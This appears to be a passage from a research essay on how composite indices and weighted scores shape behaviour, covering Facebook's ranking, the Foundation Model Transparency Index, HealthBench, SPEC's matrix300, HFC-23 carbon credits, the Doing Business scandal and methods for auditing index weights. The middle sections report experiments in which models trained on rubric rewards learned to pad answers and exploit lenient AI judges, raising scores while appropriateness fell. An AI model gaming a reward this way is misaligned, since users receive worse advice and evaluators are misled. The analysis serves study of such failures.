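The company disputes much of this account. In answers to the US Senate, Facebook (2021) wrote that it judged its products by many goals, including safety, and would not count a rise in engagement as a success if problematic content also rose. A spokeswoman told CNN that the company had tested several versions of MSI before launch and that the change was smaller than it sounded, since the old ranking already used likes, comments and shares. In a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, the company argued that polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media and has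 fallen in some countries where social media use is high. That is a good reply to the general charge that Facebook causes political division, but it doesn't settle whether the weights rewarded angry posts, and the company's own researchers concluded that they did.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index publishes its whole scoring rule, whereas Facebook kept its weights secret. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use the index to rate AI companies on what they disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power, risk tests and how people use the models. Each of the 100 indicators adds one point. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers said they aimed to encourage developers to share more.

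Topics with more indicators therefore have more weight. In the 2025 edition, 12 indicators cover how a company acquired its data, four cover the model's capabilities, and five cover the model's risks.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers' search of public sources | Original 100 |
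| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies | Original 100 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports by seven companies, the researchers' search for six | Revised 100 |

Much of the rise in scores in 2024 came from information that companies made public for the first time in their reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) counts such disclosures on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, these disclosures made up about half of all points. Several companies revealed how much computation and what hardware they had used for training, and others explained how they enforced their usage policies. Some gained points by stating that they hadn't employed people to create training data, which takes almost no effort but is useful to outsiders who had been guessing.

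The index very likely caused these disclosures, because the companies wrote the reports at the researchers' request and the information was new. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) claims more cautiously that the index improves transparency together with other interventions. Governments were preparing disclosure rules at the same time, so some companies might have published the same facts a year or two later anyway.

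The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the indicators, the companies and the method of gathering information all changed. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Leaving them out raises the 2025 average from 41 to about 49, so newcomers account for nearly half of the apparent drop. Five companies from the 2024 edition were also missing, so even without the newcomers, the two averages cover different sets of companies.

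Mistral's score fell by 37 points between the two editions, and the researchers had to collect its information themselves in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Those companies may have been more open to begin with, but a score that depends on company reports partly measures willingness to write them. Missing reports can't explain every fall, since Meta submitted one and still lost 29 points.

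Changes to the indicators don't explain all of the decline. AI21 Labs published the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. It still had one of the three highest scores in 2025.

In the 2025 results, companies are least open about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the models' economic effects. Most publish the results of many tests, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its test questions. Disclosing some of this information could lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage, but each indicator is worth one point, the same as listing the products that use the model.

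In 2025 the researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google and OpenAI, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, the index gives the richest developers only a weak incentive, and its weights matter less than they would if customers chose models by transparency.

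### How HealthBench gives points

HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, consists of 5,000 conversations about health. For each one, doctors wrote a rubric, a checklist of criteria that an answer should or shouldn't meet, and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. An AI judge decides which criteria the answer meets. The score for a conversation is:

**score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points**

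The overall result is the average over conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets negative scores to zero, while *OPD Before RL* (2026) keeps them negative.

*OPD Before RL* reproduces part of the rubric for answering a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer gets 9 points for explaining how to relieve the strain and improve posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 for not advising the user to see a professional if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse. If these three criteria were the whole rubric, an answer that omitted only the warning would score (9 + 6 − 5)/15, or 67%. An answer that omitted only the texting tip would score 60%, though many doctors would prefer it.

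The same number of points can also count for more in one conversation than in another. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that every conversation has equal weight, however many criteria it has. Six points are therefore 40% of a conversation's score when its positive points add up to 15, but 10% when they add up to 60. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent rationale for valuing one criterion above another.

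Longer answers tend to earn more points because most criteria check whether something is present. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted HealthBench's criteria and found that those that reward including something carried 76.1% of the weight, while those that check whether statements are true or penalise unwanted content carried only 22.5%. An extra paragraph may therefore meet another criterion and will seldom break one. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing what a good answer should contain is easy, but listing every way an answer could become misleading or bloated is much harder.

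One remedy is to charge for length. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), OpenAI's recent evaluations penalise longer answers on HealthBench. In its simplest form, such an adjustment works like this:

**adjusted score = score − λ · (characters beyond a set limit)**

λ is the exchange rate between text and points. If it were one percentage point per 500 characters, a model over the limit would gain from another 500-character paragraph only if it expected the paragraph to add more than one point. This discourages padding, but it doesn't help an important warning compete with a trivial tip, because two sentences of the same length pay the same charge.

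### Training a model on the points

Companies and researchers also use rubrics as a reward in reinforcement learning. A judge scores the model's answers against the rubric, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. This is a good way to study fixed weights because researchers can train the same model with different scoring rules and compare the results.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes such an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The researchers trained it on medical questions, with the weighted sum of the criteria as the reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria, also written by doctors, that was not used in training. One criterion in this set, for example, is whether the answer clearly states that the user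 needs emergency care.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with other weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
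| Rewritten all-or-nothing groups with added failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by about five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

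The researchers explain this by noting that some points are easier to earn than others. A correct decision about how urgent a case is can earn the same as a reminder to drink water, but the model can already produce the reminder. They confirmed that the reward had this weakness before any training, by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as merely rewording an answer changed it.

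Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. The one alternative set of weights the researchers tried didn't help either. The model recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness when they kept the wording of the criteria but gave credit only if every criterion in a group was met, instead of scoring each criterion separately. The gates in FrontierCode use the same idea. Even the best version stayed well below the original model, because the reward still added up the groups and the model could still gain by writing more.

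When the model was trained on a weighted sum for each domain, its appropriateness score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. A weighted sum doesn't always do harm, so a publisher would have to test each use separately.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal with another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They separated two causes, one of which is a judge that gives credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet. With a weak judge, the share of newly earned credits that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

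The other cause is the rubric, so a better judge corrects only part of the problem. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, AI judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

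Both experiments relied mainly on AI judges, and neither tested a leading model. Some of the original Qwen3-4B's high appropriateness came from cautious answers that missed most of what the rubric asked for, so training did add something. Mahmoud and colleagues can't show that the balance of the criteria caused the decline, because they didn't change that balance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has stronger evidence for its explanation, since it changed only how the criteria were combined and repeated each run three times. Of the three cases, it most clearly shows that a fixed sum can improve the score while damaging something closely related to it.

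### What evaluators run and report

Evaluators also have limited time and money, so an index could change which tests they run, fund and report. A publisher that runs its own tests, as Artificial Analysis does, has to run every component of its index on every model it ranks, so those components get more results than tests that developers can skip. But Artificial Analysis also runs many tests outside its index, so a test can get attention without being part of the index.

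Developers report results very selectively, which is why Lin and Lin had to deal with so many missing scores. This selectivity does not show that evaluators favour tests inside an index. HealthBench is a closer example. Its doctors' criteria for appropriateness are public, but according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published work reports the coverage score, which rises during training even as appropriateness falls.

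The Transparency Index gives companies a point for publishing capability tests, another for making them repeatable and a third for disclosing overlap with the training data. Companies mostly do the first and neglect the other two. This is consistent with companies choosing the easiest points, but they also have a commercial reason to publish good test results and would probably do so without the index.

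This is weak evidence that indices affect evaluators, and none of it concerns funding. A better study would count how often developers reported a test before and after it joined a prominent index, and compare the change with that for similar tests left out of the index. The tests added to the Artificial Analysis index in version 5 would be good candidates.

### Signs that a reader can check

A reader can break down a rise in the total by multiplying each component's gain by its weight. If most of the rise comes from components that developers can improve quickly, while the harder ones barely move, effort has probably gone to the easiest points. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for including something after training, up from 27.6%, while its result on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A component may also gain the most because it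 had more room to improve, so comparing the pattern with earlier models helps.

Related tests outside the index give a stronger check. If a model gains ten points on the index's coding tests but nothing on other coding tests of similar difficulty, the gain probably doesn't reflect general coding skill. This check is more reliable if the reader chooses the outside tests before looking at the results, since almost any model will do badly on some test. A lack of improvement means little if models already score near the maximum on the outside test or if it has only a few dozen questions.

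When an AI judge gives the scores, a second judge from another company can show how much of a gain depends on the first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but a stronger judge rejects. If that share grows while the score rises, the model is learning to score well with that particular judge. Both judges may reward the same padding, so it also helps to ask people which answers they prefer without showing them the rubric. Facebook's surveys in 2018 showed a decline in quality that its interaction score did not.

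Testing a model on new questions can show whether it has learned the answers to a particular test. This check is especially useful while companies don't disclose how much their training data overlaps with their tests. Suppose two models each score 80% on the published questions, but on new questions of the same kind one scores 76% and the other 62%. The new questions may be slightly harder, which could explain a four-point drop for both models, but the second model dropped 14 points more than the first. With 400 questions in each set, chance could easily produce a drop of three or four points, but a drop of 18 would be very unlikely.

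## Evidence from processor tests, emissions credits and business rankings

Three older scoring systems are better documented than the AI cases. Computer makers published their results on every program in a processor test, chemical plants reported production figures to a United Nations carbon scheme, and a law firm investigated how World Bank staff had altered a ranking of countries. The three systems went wrong for different reasons, and changing the weights would have helped some much more than others.

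### One program out of ten

In October 1988 four computer companies and a trade newspaper founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) because manufacturers were advertising their machines' speed in ways that nobody could compare. SPEC released its first suite a year later. It contained ten programs, most of them in everyday use, such as a compiler and a circuit simulator. Four mainly did arithmetic on whole numbers (integer programs) and six on numbers with a fractional part (floating-point programs).

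For each program, SPEC divided the time an old reference computer, the VAX 780, took by the time the tested machine took. A ratio of 50 meant that the tested machine was 50 times as fast. The overall score, the SPECmark, was the geometric mean of the ten ratios, calculated by raising each ratio to the power of 1/10 and multiplying the results.

Dixit explains in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* that SPEC chose the geometric mean partly because it gave each program the same weight and was relatively immune to variation on any one of them. If a machine becomes k times as fast on any one of the ten programs, its SPECmark rises by a factor of k^(1/10). Doubling the speed of one program therefore raises the SPECmark by about 7%.

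One of the ten programs, matrix300, only multiplied matrices. It spent 99% of its running time on a single line of code, according to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the processor, could speed up almost all of matrix300 by handling that line better.

Cache blocking did this. A processor works fastest on data in its cache, a small store of fast memory, but matrix300 repeatedly had to fetch numbers from the slower main memory. With blocking, the compiler restructures the program to do as much work as it can on one cache-sized piece of the matrices before fetching the next. KAP, a tool from Kuck & Associates, rewrote programs this way automatically before compilation.

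On IBM's Powerstation 550, an enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than nine times as fast, with a ratio of 729.8. It also sped up nasa7, which likewise consisted of small mathematical routines, but had almost no effect on the other eight programs. A ninefold gain on one program raises the SPECmark by 25%, since 9^(1/10) is about 1.25. This is the same increase as making all ten programs 25% faster. On the separate score for the six floating-point programs, a ninefold gain on one program raises the score by 44%.

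The published scores rose even more. *HP vs. IBM* (1991), a comparison sent to a mailing list, gives the 550 a SPECmark of 54.3, while Dixit's later table gives it 75.9, an increase of 40%. Matrix300 accounts for only part of this increase. The gain on nasa7 also contributed, and the integer score, which includes neither program, rose from 34.5 to 36.8.

An unofficial set of results at Netlib shows how much the two programs affected a comparison between IBM and Hewlett-Packard. The last two rows of the table give the mean recalculated without those programs.

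| Floating-point program | IBM 550 | HP 730 |
|---|---|---|
| spice2g6 (circuit simulation) | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| doduc (nuclear reactor simulation) | 49.4 | 66.5 |
| fpppp (quantum chemistry) | 86.8 | 105.9 |
| tomcatv (mesh generation) | 138.0 | 83.6 |
| nasa7 (seven mathematical routines) | 144.4 | 78.7 |
| matrix300 (matrix multiplication) | 729.8 | 407.7 |
| **Geometric mean of all six** | **119.7** | **101.6** |
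| Without matrix300 | 83.4 | 77.0 |
| Without matrix300 or nasa7 | 72.7 | 76.5 |

IBM led by 18% on all six programs and by 8% without matrix300. Without matrix300 and a second program, HP led by 5%. All six programs had the same nominal weight, but matrix300 had a far greater effective weight because its results varied so much more. An ordinary average would have given matrix300 even more influence, since it would have supplied 61% of IBM's average ratio of 199.

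### Why SPEC dropped matrix300

Some of this work was legitimate. Dixit, who worked at IBM, argues that users benefit from better software as well as better hardware, and that many of the improvements companies made for SPEC's tests also sped up other programs. Mashey (1995), in *gcc as benchmark*, treats matrix300 as a case of natural progress in compilers, which he distinguishes from compiler writers' frantic efforts to crack benchmarks. Case, in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, also calls cache blocking legitimate and useful, but he complains that matrix300 carried too much weight in the SPECmark, so the score exaggerated how much blocking would help real applications.

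Companies did, however, direct effort at the test itself. The textbook supplement reports that several bought or developed special compiler technology to speed up matrix300. IBM also compiled matrix300 and nasa7 with settings that it did not use for the other eight programs. A customer who ran a circuit simulator would have gained almost nothing from this work.

SPEC had included matrix300 to test a computer's memory system. After blocking, the program hardly used main memory, so it no longer served that purpose. It also finished in under six seconds on some machines, which made small timing errors important. Its input numbers were part of the program's own text, so an aggressive compiler could work out much of the answer before the program ran.

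In January 1992 SPEC replaced the suite with two new ones, one with six integer programs and the other with 14 floating-point programs. It left out matrix300, although some of the other programs still multiplied matrices. It also made all the programs read their input from files. SPEC's members voted not to combine the two suites' results into one score, despite the popularity of the SPECmark.

Slater (1992), in an editorial for the industry newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, wrote that IBM's top system fell from 160.9 on the old floating-point score to 93.6 on the new one, mainly because SPEC had dropped matrix300. Sun had gained less from that program, and its SPARCstation 2 lost only 17%. Some of each fall may be due to the nine floating-point programs that SPEC added, although it also kept the other five old programs, two of them revised.

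The old score remained in use for a time. Slater noted that IBM's press releases highlighted a SPECmark of 100.3 for the same system, although its integer score was below 50. Sun quoted only the new results for its latest workstation, which also favored Sun.

### The by-product that was worth more than the product

Carbon accounts combine greenhouse gases by multiplying the tonnes of each by a fixed factor for its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide, then adding the results. The total is a composite index whose weights come from physics. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, these weights also determined how much money people could earn.

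The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) lets investors in richer countries pay for emission cuts in developing countries and receive credits in return, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide. *The Curious Case of HFC-23*, by the American environmental group NRDC, describes how the scheme applied to HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. HFC-23 has a factor above 10,000, so a plant that burned one tonne of it could claim more than 10,000 credits.

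The rules allowed credits for up to 30 kg of HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant, a waste ratio of 3%. At a factor of 10,000, that comes to:

**0.03 tonnes × 10,000 = 300 credits per tonne of refrigerant**

Suppose, for illustration, that a credit sells for $10, a tonne of refrigerant sells for $1,500 and costs $1,200 to make, and burning a kilogram of HFC-23 costs $2.

| For one tonne of refrigerant | Amount |
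|---|---|
| Income from selling the refrigerant | $1,500 |
| Income from 300 credits | $3,000 |
| Cost of making the refrigerant | $1,200 |
| Cost of burning 30 kg of HFC-23 | $60 |
| Profit without credits or burning | $300 |
| Profit with credits | $3,240 |
| Profit with credits if nobody buys the refrigerant | $1,740 |

The credits are worth more than the refrigerant at any credit price above $5. At $10, the plant would make money by producing refrigerant it couldn't sell, if the extra waste qualified for credits.

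A plant could also earn more by making its process dirtier. If it let its waste ratio rise from 2% to 3%, it would get another 100 credits, worth $1,000, for every tonne of refrigerant. It would burn the extra HFC-23, so its own emissions would not change. But a company that bought those credits could use them to justify emitting 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and total emissions would rise.

### How the plants responded

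*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found, using data from registered projects, that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for destroying it than when they could. Their total refrigerant output also seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules. Schneider concluded that some of the claimed reductions might not be real.

EIA (2010), an environmental campaign group, describes a formal request to revise the rules, which cited the plants' own filings. According to those filings, two plants had lower waste rates while no credits were available and raised them once they could earn credits again. Several others made exactly as much refrigerant each year as qualified for credits, although their output had been lower or more variable before.

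Rising demand for refrigerant could explain higher output, but it wouldn't explain why output stopped at the limit for credits or why a plant produced more waste per tonne when credits were available. These two patterns are therefore much stronger evidence that credits influenced production than higher output alone would be.

A similar pattern appeared in Russia under another of the treaty's crediting schemes. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) studied two chemical plants in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports their finding that the plants' waste gases increased dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013. Schneider, a critic of these incentives, was by then a member of the CDM's executive board.

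The projects also destroyed gas that plants would otherwise have released, and some of the scheme's rules were cautious and gave projects fewer credits than they had earned. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) point out that the net effect on emissions depends on the balance between credits for reductions that didn't happen and reductions that received no credit. Evidence that plants produced extra waste doesn't show which is larger. The carbon total also left out the damage that the refrigerant, HCFC-22, does to the ozone layer. Another treaty, the Montreal Protocol, was phasing it out for that reason while the credits gave plants a reason to make more.

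Schneider proposed crediting plants against a strict waste benchmark instead of their own past waste ratios. In 2011 the CDM's board cut the maximum waste ratio from 3% to 1%. In the example, this lowers the credits from 300 to 100 per tonne of refrigerant, and a plant no longer gains anything by raising its ratio above 1%. The European Union, which had the largest market for the credits, stopped accepting them in its emissions trading system for reductions made from 2013 on.

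EIA had suggested abandoning the credits and paying every plant in developing countries only what it cost to burn its HFC-23, which would give plants no reason to create more of the waste gas. British companies alone bought 2.3 million HFC-23 credits in 2008. Because each tonne of HFC-23 earned more than 10,000 credits, that purchase represented less than 230 tonnes of gas. Burning that much at $2 a kilogram would cost under half a million dollars, while the credits would cost $23 million at $10 each.

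### An index built to change policy

The World Bank's Doing Business index rewarded governments for making life easier for local companies. It covered 190 economies and ten topics. Four topics concerned setting up a business: registering the company, getting building permits, connecting to electricity and transferring property. The other six were credit, minority shareholders' rights, taxes, foreign trade, contract enforcement and insolvency.

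The Bank scaled each country's results between a worst and a best value, averaged them within each topic to give a score from 0 to 100, and then averaged the ten topic scores with equal weights.

The World Bank described its ease of doing business index as a way to encourage countries to compete towards more efficient regulation, according to The Anchor's *World Bank discontinues ease of doing business reports after ethics review*. Governments responded by setting up reform committees that worked through the index's topics one by one. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018.

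With equal weights, a ten-point gain on starting a business could offset a ten-point loss on enforcing contracts. A government can often shorten company registration by merging a few forms or abolishing a fee, but making courts faster may take years and require more judges. A finance minister who wants a better rank by next autumn would therefore probably start with registration. Whether companies benefit depends on how officials apply the new rules and whether registration had been holding people back.

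Some reforms of this kind help. When Mexico introduced quicker business registration city by city in the 2000s, the economist Miriam Bruhn found that the number of registered businesses in the affected industries rose by about 5%. Most of the increase came from employees starting firms, not from informal firms registering. Mexico's programme began before the first Doing Business report, so the index did not prompt it, but Bruhn's result shows that a government working on this component might increase business creation as well as its score.

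### Altered data

Governments could also try to change the score without changing their laws. In January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how staff had improperly changed country data. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) covers the changes for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

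China was due to rank 85th in 2018. It had lobbied for a better position. China was also the Bank's third-largest shareholder, and the Bank hoped it would play a key role in a campaign to raise capital. According to press extracts in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, one early idea was to include data from Hong Kong in China's scores. When such attempts failed, staff changed the data on starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes. The Press Herald reports that the changes moved China up seven places to 78th. A senior director told the investigators that the index's leaders had acted to "push the data in a certain direction to accommodate geopolitical considerations."

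The investigators also said that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had become directly involved. Georgieva, who headed the International Monetary Fund when the report came out, said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role.

The motives differed in the other cases. Electronic Payments International reports that the team was told to boost Saudi Arabia, which paid the Bank for advisory work, after concerns that Jordan had beaten it to the top spot. Saudi Arabia then appeared in the 2020 edition as the most improved economy. For Azerbaijan, several employees blamed the personal hostility of Simeon Djankov, one of the index's founders, rather than money.

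The Bank discontinued Doing Business on 16 September 2021, the day its board authorised the release of the findings. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that the Bank referred to both the data and ethical matters involving current and former staff. An outside panel had also reviewed the method, and the Bank later used its recommendations in designing a replacement.

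### The replacement

That replacement, Business Ready or B-READY, first appeared in October 2024 with 50 economies, and the Bank plans to cover about 170 by the third edition. It again has ten topics, but it adds labour and market competition and no longer has a separate topic for protecting minority investors. According to Asia Times, it groups the results into three pillars (regulations, public services and how efficiently things work in practice) and doesn't rank countries by a single score.

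The World Bank now combines expert opinion with surveys of a representative sample of formal companies, as its *B Ready Overview* describes. This makes it harder for a government to gain much by passing a law that officials ignore. In its *General Methodology*, the Bank also promises to publish the detailed data and make its results reproducible. Outsiders who repeat the calculation can therefore notice if someone changed a score afterwards, but not if the original data contained a false answer.

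Critics doubt that the new index is different enough. Asia Times reports the objection that B-READY is still a ranking system, only more fragmented and harder to interpret. Campaigners had been raising concerns about the index's methodology since the concept note of December 2022, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *The B-Ready Project* (2023). The Bank cannot stop a newspaper from averaging the published scores into a league table, but Bank staff would then no longer decide which economy ranks first.

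### What a change of weights can cure

Giving matrix300, an exploitable program in SPEC's suite, a lower weight would have reduced the reward for exploiting it but left the exploit in place. If SPEC had halved the program's weight from 10% to 5%, the ninefold gain would still have added 12% to the score, and a compiler trick costs far less to develop than a processor that runs everything 12% faster. Only dropping the program, which is the same as giving it zero weight, removes the incentive. SPEC went further than dropping it by also adding programs and moving their input into files, which made the suite less vulnerable to the next trick. If developers can master an AI test with one narrow training method, the test itself needs a similar change.

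Prices mattered much more for HFC-23. The plants made extra waste because a credit paid many times what it cost to earn, so a lower rate would have worked. In the example, a factor of 200 instead of 10,000 would give a plant $2 for each kilogram it burned, exactly its cost. But if the price of a credit doubled to $20, making waste would become profitable again, and if it halved to $5, plants would have no reason to burn any. A factor of 200 would also greatly understate the gas's effect on the climate. The same factor was used to measure that effect and to set the payment for destroying the gas, and a value that measured the effect correctly made the payment far too high. Paying plants their costs separates the payment from the climate measure. A strict limit on the waste that qualifies for credits also helps, because it stops plants from increasing their income by producing more waste.

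No set of weights would have prevented the manipulation of Doing Business, because its own managers altered the underlying data. If the Bank had given less weight to company registration, someone who wanted a particular rank could have altered the data on another topic instead. Publishing the detailed data makes such changes riskier, and dropping the overall ranking makes them less rewarding, since a government's climb from 85th to 78th is worth announcing, while a two-point rise in its score for public services probably isn't.

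## Auditing an index

An audit starts with a table of every model's normalised result on every component. Steps 1 to 3 recalculate the index from this table in different ways. Steps 4 and 5 cover how developers could change the results. Both require more assumptions, and step 5 also requires data that publishers rarely have.

### Step 1: Compare the weights with effective importance

How much a component contributes to the differences between models depends on both its weight and how much the models' scores on it vary. If they all score between 70 and 72 on a test, that test can hardly affect their order, whatever its weight. A component with a weight of 20% therefore doesn't necessarily account for a fifth of the differences, though readers tend to assume it does.

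Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure effective importance by how much the variance of the index scores would fall, on average, if one could hold a component constant:

**importanceᵢ = Var(E[S | xᵢ]) / Var(S)**

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and E[S | xᵢ] is the average index score of models with a given result on component i. In practice, the auditor plots the index against the component, fits a smooth curve through the points, and divides the variance of the fitted values by the variance of the index. If the curve is a straight line, this ratio is the squared correlation between the component and the index.

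When the components are uncorrelated and sᵢ is the standard deviation of component i, the formula becomes:

**importanceᵢ = wᵢ²sᵢ² / Σ wⱼ²sⱼ²**

If an index gives equal weight to two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 20 and 5, they contribute (0.5 × 20)² = 100 and (0.5 × 5)² = 6.25 to its variance, or 94% and 6% of the total.

If scores on one component are four times as spread out as scores on another, weights of 20% and 80% give the two components equal influence on the ranking. But one point on the second component then offsets four points on the first, and developers respond to this exchange rate, which depends only on the weights. A publisher can give both components equal influence on the ranking and equal value per point only if their scores are equally spread out.

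Correlated components are harder to separate. In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), an AI agent runs a simulated online clothes shop. The score is 70% business (how much the shop's assets grow), 20% reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 10% continuity (the share of working periods the agent attends). The table shows two measures of importance, calculated from the average results of the seven models tested.

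| Component | Nominal weight | Squared correlation with the score | Share of the score's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 70% | over 99% | 87% |
| Reliability | 20% | 86% | 13% |
| Continuity | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The squared correlations add up to far more than 100% because the models that made more money were usually also more reliable, so the variation these two components share is counted twice. The last column uses an older measure, the covariance between a component's weighted result and the score, divided by the variance of the score. These shares add up to 100%, but a share can be negative when a component tends to fall as the others rise, one reason Paruolo and colleagues prefer their own measure. Continuity has zero importance on both measures because every model attended every period.

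Paruolo and colleagues applied their measure to six well-known indices and found large gaps between weights and importance. In a 2008 university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total importance of the six components. They describe weights as "little more than cosmetic" in cases like the 2009 Human Development Index, which gave its four components weights from 11% to 33%. The components' importance was nearly equal, between 78% and 84%, because countries that did well on one usually did well on the others.

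The largest gap between weight and importance was in the Sustainable Society Index. Two of its components had equal weights of 2/7, but the one on the use of resources had an importance of about two thirds and the other less than a tenth. This happened because of negative correlations: countries that did well on some components tended to do badly on others.

Changing the weights may not be a workable way to close such a gap. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would give the intended importance in five of the six indices, treating all relationships as straight lines. There is always exactly one solution, but in four of the five indices it included negative weights, so improving on some component would have lowered the score. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with all positive weights, which cut the weight on use of resources from 29% to 16% and raised that on the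 other component from 29% to 41%.

Correlation between components can prevent a publisher from giving them the importance it intends. Suppose two equally spread components have a correlation of 0.9, and the publisher wants the first to be three times as important as the second. Even if the second has a weight of zero, its squared correlation with the index is 0.81, compared with 1 for the first. The first is therefore at most 1.23 times as important, and only a negative weight on the second could raise the ratio. The publisher has to replace one of the components or stop claiming that one matters three times as much.

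Components that conflict cause the opposite problem. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised components have a correlation of ρ, no positive weights can give a total that correlates with both by more than:

**√((1 + ρ) / 2)**

Among better-known models, MATH and MuSR scores have a correlation of −0.64, so no weighting of the two tests can produce a total that correlates above about 0.42 with both. The total would be a poor guide to at least one of them.

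Step 1 results in a table of weights and importance, with a note on whether any positive weights would produce the importance the publisher intends.

### Step 2: Vary the weights

If reasonable people would choose different weights, the auditor should check whether those weights would change the ranking. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six tests in the Open LLM Leaderboard and counted how often the model that leads with equal weights lost first place. They also varied how far the weights tended to be from equal. The first column of the table gives the standard deviation of each weight around the equal share of 16.7%.

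| Typical distance from equal weights | Share of draws with a new leader |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 12% |
| 7 percentage points | 19% |
| 14 percentage points | 38% |
| 29 percentage points | 63% |

In the third row, every possible set of weights was equally likely, and 23 models came first at least once. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 on MATH, so someone who mainly wants help with mathematics would have better choices.

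The answer ranges from 12% to 63% depending on the spread of the weights, so an auditor could make the same ranking look solid or fragile. The weights drawn should therefore cover the range that informed people would defend. If five experts each propose a set, for example, the auditor can draw random mixtures of their proposals. An auditor learns little about a general index from a set that gives 80% to one test, because hardly anyone would choose it.

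Other rankings depend less on the weights. Raghuvanshi and colleagues recalculated StoreBench with a weight of 40% on reliability instead of 20%, and again with business alone. The top four models and the last one kept their places both times. No set of positive weights could move these five, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the leader, beats the other six models on both business and reliability, Claude Opus 4.8 beats the remaining five on both, and so on down to fourth place. Muse Spark 1.2 is last on both.

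Only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol can swap ranks. Gemini leads by 0.042 on business and GPT by 0.080 on reliability, so GPT moves ahead when the weight on reliability exceeds about half the weight on business.

The same study's comparison of models and people is less secure. Human experts who ran the shop scored 0.708, just above DeepSeek's 0.700. They scored higher on reliability (0.944 to 0.852) but slightly lower on business (0.599 to 0.614), so DeepSeek would come out ahead if only business counted. The experts' score also depends on which attempts are included. The study replaced three early attempts with later ones, two of them coached retries, and using the earliest completed attempts would lower the experts' average to 0.656.

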